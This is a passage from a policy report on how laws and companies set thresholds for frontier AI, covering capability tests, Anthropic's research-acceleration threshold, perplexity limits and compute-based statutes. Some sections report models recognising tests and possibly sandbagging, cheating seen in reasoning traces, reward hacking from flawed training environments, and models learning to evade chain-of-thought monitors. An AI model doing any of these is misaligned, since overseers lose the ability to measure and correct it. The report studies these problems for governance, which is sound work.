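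Length is also only one kind of difficulty. Testers can check automatically whether a program runs, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. METR therefore included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement may be the bottleneck in automating research, but tasks that test it are a poor basis for a legal duty, because a person has to mark them and experts may disagree about the marks.

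People often read more into the horizon than it measures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph tend to imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers, though the graph is about software engineering. A horizon also measures general ability rather than whether a model can help with a pathogen, so a legal threshold based on it would be another proxy, though probably a closer one than training compute.

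### Models that may recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model performs as well as it can. A model that recognised a test and had a reason to score low could do so deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to use elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or, if that fails, to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. Neither approach is easy to define in law, because the regulator would be relying on an estimated score that the model never achieved.

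Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before release. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although the review also found many cases of cheating. This method works only while the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI expects that more advanced models could learn to evade such monitoring, and lists this ability in its second tier for loss of control.

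The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that they hide abilities in them. Claude Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested in AISI's replayed incident. When a model recognises a test, it is harder to learn how it will behave, but not necessarily what it can do, because it may still try to solve a hacking exercise that it knows is a test.

### Anthropic's November 2026 decision

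On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The decision is one of the most important any company has announced about a threshold, and it depended very little on a test score.

In February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote its policy that month, clarified the threshold in April and revised it again in July, when it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

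Under the July version, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase and the trend seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

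To apply this rule, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The threshold also requires overall progress to speed up. If AI tools double researchers' output just as new ideas become twice as hard to find, progress continues at its old speed and the threshold isn't met, even though AI is doing much of the work.

In August Anthropic published its estimate that AI had accelerated its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. From the company's data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought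 "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", which seems right.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying the question with access to internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

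Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on the performance of current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

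The decision was reasonable, and if anything cautious, because a threshold that counts only observed acceleration would be crossed only after the acceleration had begun. But a rival with the same evidence could have waited and defended that choice just as well by citing the estimate of 1.4. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. A legal capability threshold would have to settle such disagreements between a regulator and a company that didn't want to be covered.

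### Good enough tests

Defenders of capability tests usually argue that a rough measure of dangerous abilities is more useful than an exact measure of something less relevant. A regulator might know a model's training compute to within a few per cent and still not know whether the model can break into a company's network. Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. Despite its flaws, AISI's hardest network test clearly distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors.

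The case for testing abilities directly is fairly convincing for hacking, where testers can watch a model succeed or fail at something close to the real task. It is weaker for biology, where tests measure knowledge better than laboratory skill, and weakest for AI research, where companies can't agree on what to measure. Compute doesn't replace these tests, but it is still useful as a first filter because developers can know in advance whether a compute-based rule applies to them.

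Legislators could name the danger in law instead of particular tests, and require the developer to show, with the best current methods, that its model is not close to it. Anthropic made this change to its own policy in 2024, replacing tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. For example, a finding that a model can't run a cyberattack might lapse when the developer gives it new tools.

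Flexible rules give a lot of power to whoever judges the argument. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should decide which arguments are adequate. Those bodies would need much better access than most evaluators have now. Even METR, which got unusually deep access to Anthropic, did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

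## Perplexity as a shared measure

Capability tests become less informative as models improve, and outsiders often can't see the evidence behind the results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as one way for companies to compare their models and agree when to hold back. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and developers already record it during training. A better model gets a lower score on the same text, so nobody has to invent harder questions as models improve.

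### How the score works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To find its pretraining loss, a developer shows the model text that it didn't train on, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is about 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Half the loss comes from the token with a probability of 0.1.

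A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because a program can save space by giving short codes to the tokens the model rates as likely. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to compress a huge amount of text, and that later training mostly harnesses what the model has already learned.

OpenAI has published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). Models became much better at hacking and advanced mathematics below 0.8, and began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted the earlier ones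 either. A falling loss can therefore be a sign that new abilities are coming, but it doesn't show which ones to test for.

The next window may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, so a successor would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

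### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, and once developers reached it, they could continue to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

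He ties the limits to monitoring because he expects today's methods to work less well as loss falls. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, and their written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what they are doing. Perplexity is also useful because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, and it works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind the model.

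As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should sit. His proposal also didn't name anyone to judge whether a company had reached the milestone. Altman backed him immediately, and a week later he and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers would face either a very long halt or a milestone chosen because they could reach it.

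Pachocki himself named four weaknesses of this measure. Companies test their models on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. A loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular task, such as breaking into a network. Improvements after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, can make a model far more useful without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Small reductions near that floor could therefore bring large gains in ability.

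It is hard to judge how big an improvement is without knowing the lowest possible loss. In November OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 less than GPT-6.2 Astra's. The newer model removed 18% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, and nearly half if it is 0.70.

### Why companies' scores don't match

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that people can compare only the shapes of its loss curve and OpenAI's, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's on OpenAI's. Comparing these numbers directly would make a chatbot from 2023 look like a much better predictor than one of the strongest models of late 2026.

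Part of the problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 117 for both. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would wrongly make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit.

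An evaluator could fix this fairly easily by testing every model on the same text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could readily prepare a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project). The text would have to be secret or newly written, because a model that had trained on it would predict it too well.

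The choice of test text could also affect the results. Ord points out that newer models train more on code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models on web pages, code and a mixture of other material. Results on the three sets were strongly correlated, which eases Ord's concern somewhat, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models.

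### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. His best evidence comes from four OpenAI models. The capability scores below use Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This version adds Anthropic's private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains.

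| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a similar case from Anthropic's records, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

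Loss tracked capability better in 2026. Between June and November, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model, while the models' scores rose from 169.9 to 179.4 and 186.3. Reinforcement learning probably improved over the same months, so better pretraining can't explain the whole gain. But these figures support using loss as an early warning, which Kaplan also favours.

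Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of its training data drift from that of the test. Later training could then restore the model's usefulness. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. To lower a model's score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way auditors could more easily detect.

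Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, though the model could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick could be nearly as effective. Suppose one token in every 100 is a particular formatting mark, and a company trains its model to give that mark a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.5. The average loss rises by about 0.085, which is more than half of a year's progress even at OpenAI's recent pace.

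Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data. They could also train the model a little more to see whether its loss falls suspiciously fast. Larsen and colleagues think egregious cheating would probably be discovered, but they expect some disputes to be hard to resolve. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which could raise the model's ordinary loss as a side effect.

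### The risk of more reinforcement learning

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would make development more dangerous, because companies would put smaller, cheaper pretrained models through much more reinforcement learning. That method rewards whatever earns a high score, so a mistake in the scoring can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

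As evidence that stronger pretrained models are safer, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through post-training in the same period. In an automated audit of misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it might have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere.

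A good argument on the other side is that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when asked. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring will improve too. Four audit scores from one company aren't enough to show which danger is greater, but his objection counts against limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

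He would therefore track, alongside loss, overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, how far AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people remain involved. Evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them. Kaplan would combine these checks with Amodei's proposal that companies wait some days before using a newly trained model for research on making AI more capable.

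This is more complete than a loss limit but harder to turn into a rule. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed that estimating the acceleration of research takes a lot of judgement, while a loss is at least a single number that an evaluator can reproduce.

### How much a cap would slow progress

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise without any fall in loss, and Ivanov has estimated how quickly this happens. He collected 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted an equation of this form:

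capability = a + b × loss of the pretrained model + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in capability among models with equal loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without better pretraining. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores.

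If the result applies to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, capability would rise by about 14 points instead of 27. The confidence interval for the remaining speed is wide, from 35% to 75% of the original.

Ivanov isn't sure it applies, especially once a cap has changed what companies work on. With pretraining closed to them, they would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and might improve those faster. But open-weight developers may have made some of their gains by training on the answers of stronger closed models, and a cap on everyone would slow the improvement of those closed models too. Halving is therefore a reasonable first guess, and Ivanov says it might even be the right amount of slowdown.

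### Research that builds up during a pause

A cap on finished models doesn't stop researchers from discovering better ways to train them. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused advances would build up into an "overhang." Suppose training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and companies observe a cap for six months. When it ended, they could train a model with methods nearly 2.5 times as efficient (√6 ≈ 2.45) and make much of the delayed progress at once. A company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the research, could do the same.

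Existing pretrained models may also be capable enough to create the main danger. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further post-training alone could produce an AI that outperforms the best human researchers and could then build stronger systems despite the cap.

They still favour the proposal. They analysed a simple version, in which companies don't train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and concluded that it would be good but worse than some alternatives. A delay gives people more time to prepare, and an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of that time. Companies might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. Even an imperfect standard would give companies something to amend, and could make it easier to add limits on post-training later.

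Their support depends on a reasonable third party enforcing the rule, and it would be much stronger if the rule also restricted research on pretraining methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives more weight to the drawbacks and wants at least as much attention paid to how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and how well people can monitor it, as to perplexity. These positions are closer than they sound, because Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements" and Larsen and colleagues see perplexity as one part of a larger system.

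### Stopping development and deciding who is covered

Most of this debate is about when companies should stop. A legislature could use the same perplexity threshold less strictly, to decide which developers have to test their models, report incidents and admit auditors. Companies that crossed it would have extra work but wouldn't have to stop, so they would have less reason to distort their loss. But a law also has to cover companies that never agreed to cooperate, and a regulator would need the power to inspect their training methods.

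The errors also have different consequences for a pause and for a safety law. If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, the pause would have missed o3, but other rules could still have required OpenAI to test it. If a safety law had applied only to models that reached 0.89, OpenAI would have had no duty under that law to test o3. Legislators could reduce the second problem by covering any model that crosses either a loss threshold or a capability threshold measured after training.

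Loss has one clear advantage over training compute for deciding which models the rules cover. Better pretraining methods can keep a capable model under a fixed compute threshold, but they also directly lower its loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. A loss threshold would still become outdated as post-training improved. Ivanov estimates that an open-weight model just outside the threshold could gain about seven index points a year.

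Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed more advanced systems would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning. A perplexity threshold keeps much of that assumption. The assumption fit OpenAI's models poorly between 2023 and late 2025, when, as Mowshowitz observes, almost all the progress came from post-training. It looks better now that loss has fallen rapidly during 2026, but legislators can't count on the decline to continue.

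Compute is still easier to use before training begins, and outsiders can confirm it without seeing the model. A developer can forecast a model's loss from smaller training runs, but an inspector can verify the figure only by running the pretrained model on the test text. That is simple if the developer has published the pretrained weights. For a closed model, the inspector needs access to an early version that the company may never release, and must confirm that the company actually used that version.

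## The thresholds that laws have adopted

Laws and bills on frontier AI have nearly all used training compute to decide which models to regulate, and the American ones increasingly combine it with the developer's revenue. No legislature has used perplexity for this purpose. In the table, a developer is "large" under the three state laws if its revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

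| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP, under guidelines from 2025 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
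| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Also test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the weights | In force |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Shutdown capability and safety protocol before training; outside audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
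| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue | Similar to the state laws; large developers also hire a licensed verifier | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
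| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10^26 FLOP, with higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Reports, audits and licensed verifiers; the government can issue emergency orders | In committee; a sponsor has since revised it |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers volunteer | Share models with the government before release | In effect |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Companies sign | Internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors | In effect, but voluntary |

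Of the American compute thresholds, only California's was in force at the start of December 2026.

### Which models the lines caught

President Biden's order set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP, above every model publicly known in October 2023, because it was meant for the next generation. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass that threshold was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so the threshold may never have applied to a released model.

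The EU's threshold at first covered only the most capable models, but it is coming to cover a large part of the industry. When negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of perhaps two models that outsiders believed had passed it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30, from 12 developers. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

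It also misclassifies some models. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold, although newer models are far stronger. The threshold excludes DeepSeek-R1, which was among the strongest open-weight models when it was released in January 2025.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations still covers some of the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that. California's law requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold, so it apparently required none for most of these Claude models, even the ones that advanced the frontier. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but the law wouldn't require a competitor with equally efficient methods to do so.

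### The EU's capability test

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is formally a capability threshold. The AI Act applies its stricter duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have them. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that the model is an exception.

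The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. So the Commission could have applied the stricter duties to DeepSeek-R1 without changing the law, if it had concluded that the model's abilities or reach justified them.

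This is the closest any of these laws comes to the threshold that OpenAI left undefined in 2023, but it is still vague. It compares a model to the current frontier, which doesn't show whether the frontier is dangerous. The Commission can use it to correct the mistakes of a compute threshold one model at a time, if its staff notice them.

Under the EU's lower threshold, set out in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. GPT-3, from 2020, is above that compute level. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, which gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. The provider of a model that size only has to meet the lighter duties on documentation and copyright. A company that modifies another company's model takes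 on these duties for its changes if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Newsom's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. According to LegiPlex, the bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol and build in a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. CSIS notes that the bill would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

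Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He wanted the law to take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

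Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger. The programs that generate fake sexual images are small, and so was the drug-discovery program that designed toxic molecules. But that is a better argument for adding other laws than for dropping this one, since they can coexist. His own test, based on high-risk settings and sensitive data, would also have missed a model that can break into company networks, which is dangerous without either.

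SB 1047's second condition, a training cost above $100 million, also had a defect that Newsom didn't mention. It would have exempted more powerful models as computing got cheaper. At the prices Heim and Koessler's estimates imply, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 without reaching $100 million, and about 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028. The compute needed to reach the threshold would have quadrupled without any change in the law, while better training methods were increasing the capability developers could get from each FLOP.

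New York's RAISE Act originally had the same two conditions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The final version drops the cost test and uses California's definition of a frontier model.

A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and so has the weakness he criticized. The new bill differs in its duties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Light duties make it less of a problem if the law covers a harmless model by mistake, but they don't address the dangerous small models that it leaves out. Unlike Biden's order, which left the question open, SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the compute total, according to the text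 published by Counsel Stack.

### Reports and audits instead of licences

The American and European laws that are in force or about to take effect let developers release a model without permission, as long as they explain what they have done about the risks. None of these laws sets up the kind of licensing that Altman proposed in 2023.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

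New York's law ended up nearly the same as California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. One difference is that New York's financial regulator can write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

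Illinois went further in July 2026. It is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must know about frontier-model safety and have no financial conflict of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the audit covers the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, and that the company must publish a redacted report. Audits are one of the two burdens that OpenAI's 2023 post reserved for models above its threshold. But passing the audit does not show that a company's models are safe, because the company may have followed a weak framework of its own.

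These laws also leave the capability threshold to the companies. Legislatures use compute and revenue to decide which developers must write a framework, and each developer then decides which abilities count as dangerous and how to test for them. According to the California committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore both comply while keeping their very different thresholds for automated AI research.

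This arrangement is defensible because nobody had a reliable test to write into law in 2025, and published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and criticise the weak ones. But it means that American law mostly leaves each company to define the "significant capability threshold" of 2023 in its own document.

### The federal bills

Congress has had several chances to set a national threshold. In autumn 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

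Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the bill closely follows the state laws. The bill adds a requirement that large developers hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge both whether they comply and whether their precautions are adequate. It would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which would probably suspend much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

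The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, develops the part of that draft about frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
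| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP fall into any tier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the top tier would include about five companies.

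The bill licenses the verifiers rather than the models. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this its main strength, because verifiers can update their methods while technical standards written into a statute would go out of date (King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). The verifiers would apply a rather permissive standard, which requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk only until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model that would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion.

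If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the government could still restrict its development, release or internal use through an emergency order. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer challenged an order, the Secretary would have to justify it, whereas a licence would require the developer to make its case first.

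The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, allows the regulator to raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though it requires the regulator to take better training methods into account and to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. Better methods make models below a threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it.

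Proposals to license AI models returned to the debate in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Altman proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. None would override stronger state laws.

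The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the middle estimate of how quickly training efficiency improves, it could take less than 10^26 FLOP to train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in about 15 months' time.

None of these bills was likely to pass in 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably improves the prospects for stricter rules, though Trump could still veto them.

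### Voluntary schemes

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. Its June 2026 executive order set up a scheme in which frontier developers can share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's description of the order refers only to "certain frontier AI developers" and gives no compute or capability threshold. A voluntary scheme can work without one because companies can decline to take part.

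The White House Accord of 29 September covers the companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Lau and colleagues list their commitments, which include independent external auditors and a committee to review the findings, and mention no threshold. The accord would therefore apply to a signatory however capable its models are, but not to any other company, even one with a better model. The administration's AI task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

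Practice may be stricter than these documents suggest. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the United States already has something like a licensing system for frontier models, but without a published threshold or a statute that a company could cite in court.

### Thresholds based on the developer

A list of signatories is a crude entity threshold, meaning one that picks out companies rather than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for a more principled version because they think the risk lies in everything a frontier developer does, including its work on models it uses only internally. A rule that applies to one finished model at a time would leave out much of that activity.

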